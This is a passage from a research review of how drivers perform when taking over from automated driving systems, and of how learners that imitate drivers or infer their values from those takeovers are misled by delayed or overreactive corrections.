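*Takeover performance according to the level of disengagement during automated driving* (Gallouin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared four levels of disengagement. Forty people each faced 16 emergencies in a simulator at 90 km/h, four at each level, with an average time budget of 4.2 seconds. This gave about 160 takeovers per level.

| Condition | Collisions |
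|---|---|
| Watching the road, no takeover request | 48 |
| Watching the road, with a takeover request | 24 |
| Playing a word game, with a takeover request | 27 |
| Reclined with eyes closed, with a takeover request | 40 |

When both groups got a warning, drivers who had been watching the road crashed about as often as those who had been absorbed in a game. Drivers who had been watching the road crashed twice as often without a warning as with one. Their main difficulty seems to have been noticing that the car would not deal with the hazard, rather than seeing the hazard. This matters for supervised systems, where drivers often take over without a request from the car.

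Closing their eyes may have made drivers less aware, but they were also lying back at 40 degrees and had further to reach. Gallouin and colleagues tested differences in takeover time for statistical significance but report no such test for collisions, so the small difference between 24 and 27 means little. The gap between 24 and 48 is more convincing.

### Steering that no longer suits the car

Drivers learn how far to turn the wheel for a given bend and keep adjusting as conditions change, a process researchers call perceptual-motor calibration. A driver who switches to a car with more sensitive steering will turn too sharply at first. A driver can make a similar error after taking over from automation if the car's speed changed while the automation was on.

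Russell (2015), in *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties*, gives the relation for a car in a steady turn:

r/δ = U / [N(L + KU²)]

Here r is how quickly the car rotates, δ is the angle of the steering wheel and U is the speed. N is the steering ratio, the number of degrees the steering wheel must turn to turn the road wheels by one degree. L is the distance between the axles, and K describes how the car's response to steering changes with speed. If K is zero, doubling the speed doubles how quickly the car rotates for the same steering wheel angle. The sideways acceleration is r times U, so it quadruples. Both increases are smaller in cars with a positive K, but a driver who hands over control in a town and takes it back on a motorway still needs much smaller steering movements than before.

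Russell tested this in a real car on a closed course. Ten drivers made lane changes at about 18 mph, and the car steered itself back to the start after each one. Each driver made four lane changes with a normal steering ratio of 15:1, ten with a ratio of 2:1, and six more with the normal ratio. The 2:1 ratio made the steering 7.5 times as sensitive. With K at zero, that increase is like speeding up from about 9 mph to 67 mph.

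On the first attempt with the sensitive steering, drivers turned the wheel back and forth much more often, their steering peaked too early, and the car moved less smoothly. All of these measures improved over the next nine attempts, and by the tenth they no longer differed significantly from normal. Each attempt took about 15 seconds, so the drivers needed up to two and a half minutes of practice.

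When the normal ratio returned, the drivers made the opposite error, and their steering peaked later than it had at the beginning. This after-effect suggests that the drivers had learned a new relation between the wheel and the car and were still using it. Lack of awareness or general nervousness would be hard to reconcile with it. However, the three measures other than steering timing went straight back to normal.

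Knowing about the change did not prevent the problem. According to Kubota (2016), a Stanford news report on the published version of this research, all 22 drivers got a warning and could try the steering on a straight stretch first. Those with the sensitive steering still wobbled the wheel, although not enough to miss the lane change. The published paper, *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (2016), adds that drivers did not need to adapt when the wheel became heavier to turn. Poor tuning therefore seems to arise when the same movement of the wheel has a different effect on the car.

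Russell's drivers could not see the change coming, because the car's real speed stayed the same. On an actual trip, a driver can see the scenery go by faster and might adjust in advance. Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019) tested whether drivers do this in *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*. Twenty people took over on simulated bends after 10 to 12 seconds of automated steering. In some trials, the ground texture moved as if the car were going 50% faster or slower than it really was. When this illusion continued during manual driving, the car's position differed by roughly 10 centimetres between the fast and slow versions. When the illusion stopped at the takeover, there was no reliable difference.

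If drivers had adjusted their steering to the false speed while watching, they should have steered wrongly when they took over. Mole and colleagues concluded that the drivers probably hadn't adjusted. The drivers could instead have adjusted and then readjusted almost instantly, but in earlier experiments such errors took a few seconds to develop. The automated stretches were also very short, so the result may not apply to someone who has watched a motorway for half an hour.

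There is less evidence that tuning fades when nothing about the car has changed. The review by Mole and colleagues lists how long tuning lasts without active steering as an open question. Russell's change was also much larger than most changes drivers would meet. A speed increase from 60 to 70 mph during automation would cause a far smaller error.

### An experiment that varied looking and practice separately

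*Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving* (Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing the two explanations against each other. In a simulated car travelling at 130 km/h, all the drivers watched a stream of letters and pressed a button whenever a number appeared. Half saw the letters on the windscreen, in line with the road, and half saw them on a tablet near the gear lever. Within each half, some drivers had to take over four times during the trip and drive manually for at least 30 seconds each time. For the others, the car drove itself without interruption.

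After about 13 minutes, all the drivers got a takeover request as two crashed cars appeared beyond a curve, 4.8 seconds ahead. Dillmann and colleagues analysed how 88 drivers steered over the next six seconds.

| Measure | Letters on the windscreen | Manual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Time until hands were on the wheel | Shorter | No significant effect |
| Time until automation was off | Shorter | Shorter |
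| Variability of steering wheel angle | Lower | Lower |
| Top speed of steering wheel movement | No significant effect (p = 0.056) | Lower |

Practice and the position of the letters both had small to medium effects, which suggests that tuning and awareness both matter. The effects seemed to add up. Drivers with both advantages switched off the automation 0.55 seconds sooner than those with neither, and their steering was 37% less variable. Drivers with only one advantage did not differ significantly from those with neither.

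The experiment shows that both looking and practice can help, but it can't show how much of the problem is a lack of awareness and how much is poor tuning. Dillmann and colleagues controlled where people looked but didn't measure what they understood, and someone searching for numbers on the windscreen may notice little of the traffic beyond it. Practice tunes a driver's steering, but it also makes them look at the road every few minutes and lets them rehearse the takeover, which may be why it shortened the time to switch off the automation. All the drivers had rehearsed four takeovers beforehand, which reduces the effect of the extra rehearsal but doesn't remove it.

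Another possible cause of the steering results is that some drivers started later. Suppose a car has to move sideways by a distance w in a time t, speeding up sideways for the first half and slowing down for the second. The sideways acceleration it needs is 4w/t². The reported difference of 0.55 seconds, or 29%, implies that drivers with both advantages switched off the automation after about 1.35 seconds and those with neither after about 1.9. The first group then had about 3.45 seconds before reaching the crashed cars, and the second about 2.9. The later drivers therefore needed (3.45/2.9)² ≈ 1.4 times as much sideways acceleration, even if they steered perfectly. Their steering varied about 1.6 times as much. The calculation ignores braking, but it suggests that much of the difference in steering could come from the delay.

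Dillmann and colleagues recruited 140 BMW employees and excluded 52, mostly because of software errors. With 88 people left, the lack of a significant interaction is weak evidence that the two effects are additive.

### How much of the decline belongs to the situation

Takeovers often happen because something difficult is ahead, such as roadworks or a stopped car, so comparing the driving that follows with ordinary driving exaggerates the harm done by automation.

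Drivers given little notice swerve and brake harder, but Louw and colleagues object to treating this as a sign of a worse takeover. They suggest judging a response by whether it suits the danger at that moment, and by this standard most of their drivers responded appropriately. However, a driver who reacts late can still be to blame for the danger they end up in.

A fairer comparison puts manual drivers in the same situation. The review by Mole and colleagues describes an experiment by Navarro, François and Mars in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle either while steering manually or just after automated steering. Both groups looked at the obstacle at about the same time, but those who had just taken over steered more sharply. The obstacle was the same, so the situation can't explain the difference. Poor tuning could, but so could a change in where drivers looked. During automation, they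 looked less at the stretch of road just ahead, which people normally use to guide their steering. Louw and colleagues cite another experiment, by Blommer and colleagues, in which drivers took longer to begin avoiding a hazard after automation than in manual driving.

So the situation explains only part of the decline. Favaro and colleagues' comparison with manual driving on an identical curve also suggests this.

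### What each cause does to a recording

A driver who is unaware of what is around the car may choose the wrong manoeuvre and carry it out well. Suppose a driver swerves smoothly around a parked van and into the path of a cyclist they haven't noticed. If the car's cameras recorded the cyclist, the training data will pair a clear view of a cyclist with a swerve toward them. The mistake can't be detected from the steering, because the steering is smooth. More recordings won't correct the error if other drivers also tend to overlook cyclists.

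A driver with poor tuning is more likely to choose the right manoeuvre but carry it out unevenly. They go around the van on the correct side but turn too far and have to steer back. Behavioural cloning with a squared-error loss pulls the policy toward the average action in each situation, so over many recordings errors tend to cancel out if they are equally likely in either direction, but not if they mostly go one way. If cars often speed up while the automation is on, drivers will tend to oversteer when they take over, and a policy trained on their corrections will learn to oversteer too. A system that uses people's actions to infer what they want faces a related problem, because it has to tell a mistaken choice from a clumsy movement.

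A sharp manoeuvre may be right in a difficult situation, so an engineer who removed every hard swerve as noise would discard some of the best examples of how to avoid a crash. However, the policy can only learn when such manoeuvres are needed if its observations include how close the danger was. Otherwise it may copy emergency braking on a quiet road.

The causes also stop affecting the recording at different times. Drivers can regain awareness by looking around, even before they touch the wheel, and in a simple scene this may take only two or three seconds. But if the car's response has changed, they have to steer several times to adjust to it. So a driver who takes over on a long straight road may understand the traffic and still turn too sharply at the first bend a minute later.

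## Do the simulator findings hold on real roads?

Drivers who take over in calm traffic on a real road seem to drive almost normally within seconds. This is the strongest challenge to the simulator findings, which come largely from emergencies. But many of the corrections used for training come from people who were supervising a system and got no warning before they stepped in. On a test track, 28% of such drivers crashed into an obstacle in plain view.

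### Calm takeovers in real traffic

*Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023) challenges the simulator findings. Twenty people drove a set route through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area in a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a person secretly does the driving that seems to be automated. When conditions allowed, participants could let the car drive and do something else until they had to take over. Rydström and colleagues found that after-effects, meaning changes in manual driving caused by the automated driving before it, were close to negligible. Drivers also took over faster with practice, even though most of them gradually began to do other things while the car drove.

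According to *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), the evidence consists of continuous measures of lane position and steering wheel position, which quickly returned to the level of manual driving. Naujoks and colleagues had a similar result on German motorways, where drivers' control became stable within five seconds, according to *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022). That is about half the lowest plausible estimate from simulators.

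These studies leave out the situations in which simulator drivers did worst. Nobody had to avoid an obstacle, and the Bay Area drivers were in congested traffic, where steering errors have little effect. According to Russell's relation between steering and speed, the same steering wheel angle can produce about 19 times as much sideways acceleration at 65 mph as at 15 mph. A wobble too small to notice in a traffic jam could take a car out of its lane on a motorway. A group of 20 drivers is also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

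However, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) point out in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that most evidence on takeovers comes from simulators, which are safe and easy to control but can't reproduce the variety of real traffic. Many simulators also lack realistic motion, which drivers use to judge how hard they are steering and braking. In an experiment by Eriksson, Banks and Stanton that Pipkorn and colleagues describe, takeovers took 1.4 seconds longer in a simulator than on the road. Pipkorn and colleagues knew of no study that had directly compared after-effects in the two settings.

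### Steering through roadworks on a test track

Pipkorn and colleagues gave drivers a harder task than the road studies did. Seventeen Volvo employees followed another car around a test track and had to steer through a narrow course of traffic cones at 60–70 km/h. They did this once for practice, once as a manual baseline, once after 4.5 minutes of simulated automation, and once after 14 minutes of it. They played a game on a tablet during the automation. The takeover request came five to seven seconds before the car ahead moved aside and revealed the cones.

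| Average | Manual | After 4.5 minutes | After 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the first cone when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
| Top speed | 17.96 m/s | 18.92 m/s | 18.90 m/s |
| Peak forward acceleration | 0.85 m/s² | 1.04 m/s² | 1.17 m/s² |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |
| Peak steering wheel angle (to one side) | 15.8° | 17.1° | 19.1° |

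Nobody hit a cone, and drivers began to steer slightly earlier after automation than in manual driving. Averaged over the two durations, their peak accelerations were 1.2 to 1.3 times as high as in manual driving. In two simulator experiments that Pipkorn and colleagues use for comparison, accelerations were 1.7 to 3 times as high. The researchers suggest that the car slowed while drivers felt for the accelerator, and that drivers then sped up to catch the car ahead.

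The extra speed explains much of the rougher driving, but perhaps not all of it. Top speed was about 5% higher after automation, which would raise sideways acceleration on the same path by about 11%. It rose by 15% after the short automated stretch and 23% after the long one. Speed can also affect how far drivers need to turn the wheel. For a bend of radius R, Russell's relation for a steady turn becomes δ = N(L + KU²)/R, so a 5% rise in speed increases the required angle by 11% at most. The peak angle rose by 8% after the short stretch and 21% after the long one. Drivers may therefore have steered slightly too sharply after 14 minutes of automation, although the data are also consistent with no difference between the two durations.

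The order of the runs may have hidden some after-effects. Drivers always did the manual baseline on their second run through the cones and the runs after automation on their third and fourth, so they had more practice by then. Pipkorn and colleagues also measured driving only from 100 metres before the first cone. At these speeds, drivers reached that point up to about 2.5 seconds after taking over, so the analysis may have missed their first movements.

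The longer automated stretch mainly caused trouble with the controls. Drivers had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds to take over. After 14 minutes of automation, four of the 17 drivers released the buttons too soon, but none did after 4.5 minutes.

### How the timing of the hazard affects the result

In many simulator studies, the takeover request and the hazard appear at the same moment. A driver who has been using a tablet must then put it aside, find the wheel and pedals, and avoid a crash, while a manual driver in the comparison group already has their hands and feet in place. Part of the measured decline therefore comes from the time it takes to get ready.

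Pipkorn tested this on a track by giving drivers time to prepare. After 30 minutes of simulated automation, they got a takeover request either 18 or 9 seconds before they would reach a stationary object. A car ahead hid the object until about three seconds before the driver would reach it, then changed lanes. A comparison group drove with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance but leaves steering to the driver.

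Nobody crashed. Drivers who got the early request generally braked sooner, some before the object came into view. Those who got the late request responded slightly later than the comparison group, even though they'd had about six seconds to prepare.

Pipkorn argues that researchers should separate this preparation time from other effects of automation, such as poor awareness. That is right for studying whether automation makes people drive worse. It matters less for training data, because a recorded swerve is equally late whether the driver was confused or reaching for the wheel.

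### Attention returns more slowly than control

Drivers on real roads can steer steadily before they are paying full attention. In another of Pipkorn's experiments, 30 people each responded to four takeover requests on public roads in Sweden. For up to 15 seconds after a request, they looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers did. Drivers took an average of 2.9 to 4.1 seconds to switch off the automation across her experiments with takeover requests. They may therefore have been in control for about 11 seconds before they were watching the road as closely as usual. About 5% switched off the automation without first looking ahead.

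When a car's automation disengages, drivers look at the dashboard to find out what they need to do. *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, reports this behaviour in everyday driving. Fourteen people in the Boston area each drove a Cadillac for a month with Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways. In the five seconds after the system disengaged, the share of glances at the road fell from 83% to 68%, and the share at the dashboard rose from 8% to 27%. In most cases the car still controlled its own speed, so the driver had taken back only the steering.

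Neither result shows that drivers misunderstood the traffic, but a driver who steers smoothly may still not have checked their surroundings.

### Supervisors who get no warning

In the most worrying result from outside a simulator, 28% of drivers crashed even though they were supposed to be watching the road. Pipkorn analysed an experiment in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable assisted driving system on a test track for 30 minutes. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed an inflatable car or a stuffed bin bag in the road, and the system neither reacted nor gave a warning.

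They had seen the object. All the drivers were watching the road closely, and all but one looked surprised, yet some never put their hands on the wheel. In interviews, those who crashed said they had expected the car to avoid the object. Only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed, and requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't make them steer any sooner.

When other drivers faced the same event after a takeover request, none crashed, although they had been free to do other things beforehand. Similarly, in the simulator experiment by Gallouin and colleagues, drivers who watched the road crashed twice as often without a warning as with one. Distraction is therefore not the only cause of long intervention delays, which may be a bigger problem for supervisors than for Level 3 drivers who get good notice.

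The crash rate itself won't apply to ordinary roads. The drivers worked for Volvo, the obstacles were soft, and the system drove almost perfectly for half an hour before it failed. People who supervise a robot that makes frequent mistakes have more reason to stay ready.

Supervisors do much better when the error is a sudden movement of the car. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* (Witt, Raisch and colleagues) tested 20 drivers on highways in Phoenix, Arizona. A safety driver in the passenger seat secretly made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, first with a warning and later without one. In the 18 cases with usable video, drivers reacted 0.4 to 1.4 seconds after the drift began. They were significantly slower without a warning, even though they had already experienced one drift.

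Everyone kept control of the car, but several crossed the lane marking with one wheel. Some reacted very strongly, which was one reason the safety driver sometimes helped steady the car. This is direct evidence of overreaction in real traffic, although Witt and colleagues don't report how far these drivers turned the wheel. The conditions were also nearly ideal, because the safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and no other vehicle was in the way.

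The contrast with the inflatable car probably depends on how obvious it was that the driver had to act. A car veering towards a barrier is plainly making a mistake, but a driver who trusts the car may wait to see whether it brakes for an obstacle.

Experience may correct people's beliefs about a system more than it speeds up their reactions. In Witt and colleagues' study, seven of the 11 newcomers thought the system was responsible for the driving, compared with one of the seven regular users. The two groups' reaction times did not differ significantly, but both groups were very small.

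### Why people take over in everyday driving

Most takeovers are unlike the ones in these experiments. At low levels of automation, drivers start far more takeovers than the system does, according to *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), which cites *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020), among others.

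Schwager and colleagues asked drivers why they intervened. For a week, Porsche employees commuted with a system that controlled the car's speed, including slowing down for bends and lower speed limits, while they steered. The drivers recorded a voice note after each intervention. The 17 with usable data intervened 3,335 times in 92.8 hours, or about once every 1.7 minutes. The table gives each driver equal weight.

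| Reason for intervening | Share |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| Situations outside the system's design, mostly traffic | 27.7% |
| Wrong data from maps, signs or sensors | 12.3% |
| Unintentional | 2.3% |
| Unknown or other | 3.7% |

Typical preferences were to go faster through a roundabout or to speed up before reaching a higher speed limit. In some of these interventions, the driver only changed the target speed with a lever, so they were not takeovers. Such changes on straight roads made up about 19% of all interventions. Without them, preferences would account for roughly 43%.

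Drivers differed greatly in what they corrected. Six of the 17 together made more than 80% of the interventions to slow down later for a lower speed limit, and five made more than half of those to speed up early for a higher one. Some of the variation may come from their different routes. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) also reports that individual drivers intervened consistently only at particular places. Someone might speed up in the same few bends every day but leave the system alone in similar ones. A policy trained on all the drivers' corrections could learn a compromise that suits few of them.

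The 2026 paper by Schwager and colleagues also describes corrections as delayed and overreactive, but it takes this from earlier work on imitation learning and doesn't measure it. One recording shows that even an alert driver's correction can be a poor example. As the car slowed for two successive speed limits, the driver pressed the accelerator four times, and each time the system slowed the car again. The driver said afterwards that they had wanted to slow down later and more smoothly. A policy that copied the pedal presses would drive jerkily.

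Because these drivers were steering throughout, the results may not apply to Level 2 systems. To study those, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have filmed people using Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot on their own trips. Gershon and colleagues examined 428 disengagements by 14 Cadillac drivers in 2021. Dalgaard (2021) reports in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* that control changed hands about ten times per drive, and not in response to danger. Yang and colleagues later classified 739 driver-initiated takeovers in Cadillacs and Teslas as normal, braking, accelerating or evasive. However, Schwager and colleagues point out that nobody asked the drivers in these recordings why they took over, so the reasons are partly guesswork.

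Some drivers act before anything has gone wrong. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), based on interviews with 103 Tesla users, suggests that people disengage the automation when they anticipate a problem. Such a correction has no intervention delay, and the driver may be fully prepared. It may be a good example of how to handle the road ahead, but it doesn't show whether the system would have failed.

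### Which findings apply to supervisors

Supervisors who are watching the system are still likely to act late, as distracted drivers do, because waiting to see whether the system will cope uses up time. They are also likely to overreact when the delay leaves little room, or when the car responds differently from how they remember.

The effects of phones, tablets and other objects are less relevant to a safety driver who has empty hands and has been following the traffic, because they don't have to put anything down or work out the situation from scratch. The long takeover times of drivers who were reading or holding a device would exaggerate the delay for an attentive safety driver.

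Drivers supervising automation don't always stay attentive. In a trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, 20 volunteers drove cars with partial automation for four weeks. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to disengage from driving, according to a summary by the US Department of Transportation. By contrast, NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a US government study of 120 drivers, found behaviour consistent with active supervision.

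Expertise may help people stay alert, at least for a while. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a simulated Level 3 car in Dutch traffic jams and asked them to think aloud. The assessors mostly kept monitoring the traffic even though the system allowed them to stop. But they sat in the back with an unconnected steering wheel, so the experiment didn't measure how well they would have driven. The sessions were also short, whereas a safety driver may supervise an uneventful system for hours. Monotony could therefore plausibly leave supervisors only partly aware, but the effect probably varies with the person, the length of the shift and how often the system makes mistakes.

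### Where the evidence for a decline is strong

There is good evidence that people drive markedly worse in urgent takeovers, when they have only a few seconds to notice a hazard, get ready and respond. Simulators may exaggerate the size of this decline, but late reactions and some very strong ones also occur in real cars. There is also good evidence that supervisors who get no warning react late. The evidence that they then drive worse than usual for ten seconds or more is much weaker, because the real-car experiments with supervisors measured reaction times and crashes rather than how long their driving took to settle.

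There is little good evidence that drivers' control declines markedly after a calm takeover with adequate notice, and little reason to expect it to when an alert driver briefly adjusts the car's speed. Drivers' attention may take longer to recover than their steering, but in light traffic this rarely affects what they do. Any estimate for robot operators based on drivers is an extrapolation, because operators often have time to think before moving a stationary robot arm.

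In recordings of everyday driving, people probably take over more often out of preference or for routine manoeuvres than in emergencies, so most corrections may show no marked decline in driving quality. But the urgent corrections are the most valuable for training.

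## What would a learner wrongly conclude about a person's values?

A reward learner that treats the hard braking forced by a late correction as the driver's choice can infer that the driver cares much less about comfort than they do. More recordings don't fix this, because drivers mostly err in the same direction. A good model of how people take over would reduce the learner's error, but building one requires assumptions about what people want, not just recordings of their behaviour.

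### How a reward learner interprets an action

The standard model assumes that people usually choose what is best for them and sometimes don't. The probability that a person picks action a in situation s is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of the action to the person, including its later consequences, and β is how reliably they choose well. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call β the rationality constant. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best action. Suppose a driver can brake or swerve, and values braking one unit more. They brake 73% of the time if β is 1 and 99% of the time if β is 5. Researchers call someone who chooses this way noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

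The learner uses this model to infer a person's values from their actions. It picks the value function that makes the recorded actions most probable, or it assigns a probability to each possible value function. The model allows for mistakes, but it assumes that an action's probability depends only on its value, so very bad mistakes should be rare and equally bad mistakes should be equally common.

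The model also relies on three assumptions that a takeover can break:

1. The person sees the situation. The learner evaluates Q in the situation that the car recorded. A driver who hasn't noticed a cyclist is choosing an action for an empty lane.
2. The person acts in time. If the driver starts braking late, the learner may assume that they wanted to start late.
3. The person does what they intend. A driver who means to turn the wheel by 10 degrees may turn it by 20 because they have lost their feel for the car. The learner takes 20 degrees as the choice.

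Takeovers aren't unique in this respect, since the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). But the errors after a takeover are unusually lopsided, because a driver can easily respond to the AI's mistake several seconds late and can hardly respond several seconds before it happens.

### An example with a stopped queue

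Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and there is a stopped queue 100 metres ahead. Stopping from speed v within a distance d takes a steady deceleration of v²/2d, so a driver who brakes at once needs 2 m/s². If instead the car fails to brake and the driver takes control 2.5 seconds later, only 50 metres remain, and stopping takes 4 m/s².

The learner assumes that the driver picks the deceleration a that minimises

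k a² + v/(2a)

The first term is discomfort, and k is how much the driver cares about it. The second term is the time lost. Braking to a stop takes v/a seconds, and at full speed the car would have covered the same distance in half that time. Harder braking loses less time because the car can stay at full speed for longer before slowing down.

The derivative is zero at the minimum, so 2ka = v/(2a²) and k = v/(4a³). The table shows what the learner infers after different delays.

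| Delay | Distance left | Deceleration | Inferred k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 m | 2.0 m/s² | 0.625 |
| 1 s | 80 m | 2.5 m/s² | 0.320 |
| 2.5 s | 50 m | 4.0 m/s² | 0.078 |
| 3.5 s | 30 m | 6.7 m/s² | 0.017 |

The driver's true weight on comfort, k, is 0.625 in every row. A delay of 2.5 seconds doubles the deceleration, and because the inferred k varies inversely with the cube of deceleration, it falls to one eighth of its true value. Even a one-second delay nearly halves it. In general, a delay of τ seconds multiplies the inferred k by (1 − vτ/d)³, so the error depends on the fraction of the available distance used up during the delay. The same delay therefore causes a larger error at high speed or close to the hazard.

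A car that acted on the wrong value would drive to within 50 metres of every queue and then brake at 4 m/s², braking as late as the driver did even though it had seen the queue in good time.

Whether a real learner makes this mistake depends on what it counts as the driver's choice. A learner that evaluates the whole approach, from 100 metres out to standstill, will make the mistake. A more careful learner starts at the takeover, when the queue is 50 metres away, and takes into account that braking more gently than 4 m/s² would cause a crash. Since the driver picked the gentlest option left, this learner can conclude only that k is at least 0.078. That is correct but weak, because it covers both drivers who care a lot about comfort and drivers who hardly care.

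Starting at the takeover also doesn't keep a driver's clumsiness from misleading the learner. If a startled driver brakes at 6 m/s² when 4 would have been enough, the distance no longer explains the extra braking, so the learner infers a k of 0.023, which is 27 times too low.

### Random error and bias

Random errors do less damage, because they mainly affect β. Suppose the driver's preferred deceleration is a*, and the value of any other deceleration a falls with the square of its distance from a*, so that Q = −(a − a*)². The noisy-rational model then predicts a normal distribution centred on a*, with variance σ² = 1/(2β), so β = 1/(2σ²). If the driver's decelerations have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the inferred β is 2. If the standard deviation triples to 1.5 m/s² after a takeover, the inferred β falls by a factor of nine, to 0.22. The learner still finds the right a*, but treats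 each action as weaker evidence of it.

More data reduces random error but not the bias from delay. The average of n recordings has a standard error of σ/√n. If the standard deviation σ is 1.5 m/s², the standard error is 0.15 m/s² for 100 recordings and 0.015 m/s² for 10,000. If delay makes drivers who would like to brake at 2 m/s² brake at 4 m/s² on average, a learner with 10,000 recordings will conclude with near certainty that they prefer 4 m/s².

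In practice, some drivers take over promptly and others very late, so delay makes their recordings varied as well as biased. A learner that doesn't model delay would mistake them for recordings of one erratic driver who likes to brake hard.

Assuming the wrong noise level (β) is often harmless. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers from a series of orders how much weight a person gives each of several features. The paper proves that if the robot uses the single most likely set of weights, it acts the same way whatever noise level it assumes. A wrong noise level multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which doesn't change which action is best. This no longer holds if the robot combines the orders with prior beliefs about the person, because the noise level then determines how much the orders count.

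An engineer could also vary β between actions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes this for language models trained on people's comparisons of their outputs, with a lower β for comparisons that are likely to be biased. For corrections, β could be low just after the takeover and rise as the driver settles. This helps if the learner has better evidence about the same choice, such as the driver's manual braking. But if every recording of a queue starts late, giving them all less weight doesn't change their average of 4 m/s².

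### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes

A human observer would probably say that the driver in the example reacted late. The learner's explanation, that the driver likes hard braking, fits the recording equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so no behaviour has a unique explanation in these terms.

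All of these explanations fit the driver's braking perfectly:

- The driver wants to brake gently but reacts 2.5 seconds late.
- The driver wanted to do exactly what they did, and never makes mistakes.
- The driver doesn't want anything, and brakes this way regardless.
- The driver wants the opposite of gentle, timely braking, but always acts against their own wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more recordings couldn't rule out any of these explanations. Machine learning researchers often prefer the simplest explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They show that this preference doesn't solve the problem in any reasonable programming language. Explanations in which the person never errs, or wants nothing, are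 among the shortest possible, and the one with reversed wishes is about as short as the sensible one because it only adds two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation must be longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify the size of every human bias.

They conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. It's easy to think of plausible ones for takeovers: people don't choose to notice a queue late, their taste in braking doesn't change when the automation comes on, and their ordinary manual driving is closer to what they want than their first few seconds after a takeover. With these assumptions, an engineer could compare a driver's corrections with their manual driving and treat the difference as error.

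The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. But somebody has to choose the assumptions and may choose the wrong ones. For instance, a driver may be happy to brake hard but dislike it when the car does.

It might help to assume that people's behaviour improves over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyse what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning to act well, a little like a driver getting used to the steering again. An observer that knows only that the person's average loss shrinks towards zero can work out which action is best but not, in general, how much better it is than the others. If the person is noisily rational and their estimates of the values become accurate, the observer can recover the values too, just by counting how often the person picks each action.

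Both results require a long enough series of actions for the later ones to outweigh the early mistakes. A driver who hands back control after five seconds may still be making those mistakes. A driver also gets only one chance to brake on time for a particular queue, so later actions can't make up for braking late.

### How accurate the model of the driver has to be

No model of a driver will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a worrying answer and a reassuring one.

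In the worst case, a learner can get a person's values badly wrong even if its model of their behaviour is arbitrarily close to accurate in every situation. Hong and colleagues prove this for continuous actions, such as steering and braking, by constructing an artificial person who differs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset. Real drivers are very unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

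The reassuring answer applies if behaviour depends on values in a regular way. Roughly, if raising a value parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. (The formal condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the parameters.) Then

expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the person's real behaviour is from the model's predictions, and c is how strongly concave the logarithm is. A slightly wrong model then leads to slightly wrong values.

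Hong and colleagues checked this with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before they moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the learner's model of the players more realistic, its estimate improved steadily. The researchers pooled the ten people's recordings to train one imitation player, so this tests a typical bias and not the differences between individuals.

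The difficulty with takeovers is that D may be large. If the model and the real driver have the same spread σ but their average decelerations differ by δ, then D = δ²/(2σ²). In the queue example, δ is 2 m/s², and with a spread of 0.5 m/s², D is 8. Even a rough correction for the delay is worth making. If the engineer's correction brought δ down to 0.5 m/s², D would fall to 0.5, which is 16 times smaller.

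### When a known bias is useful

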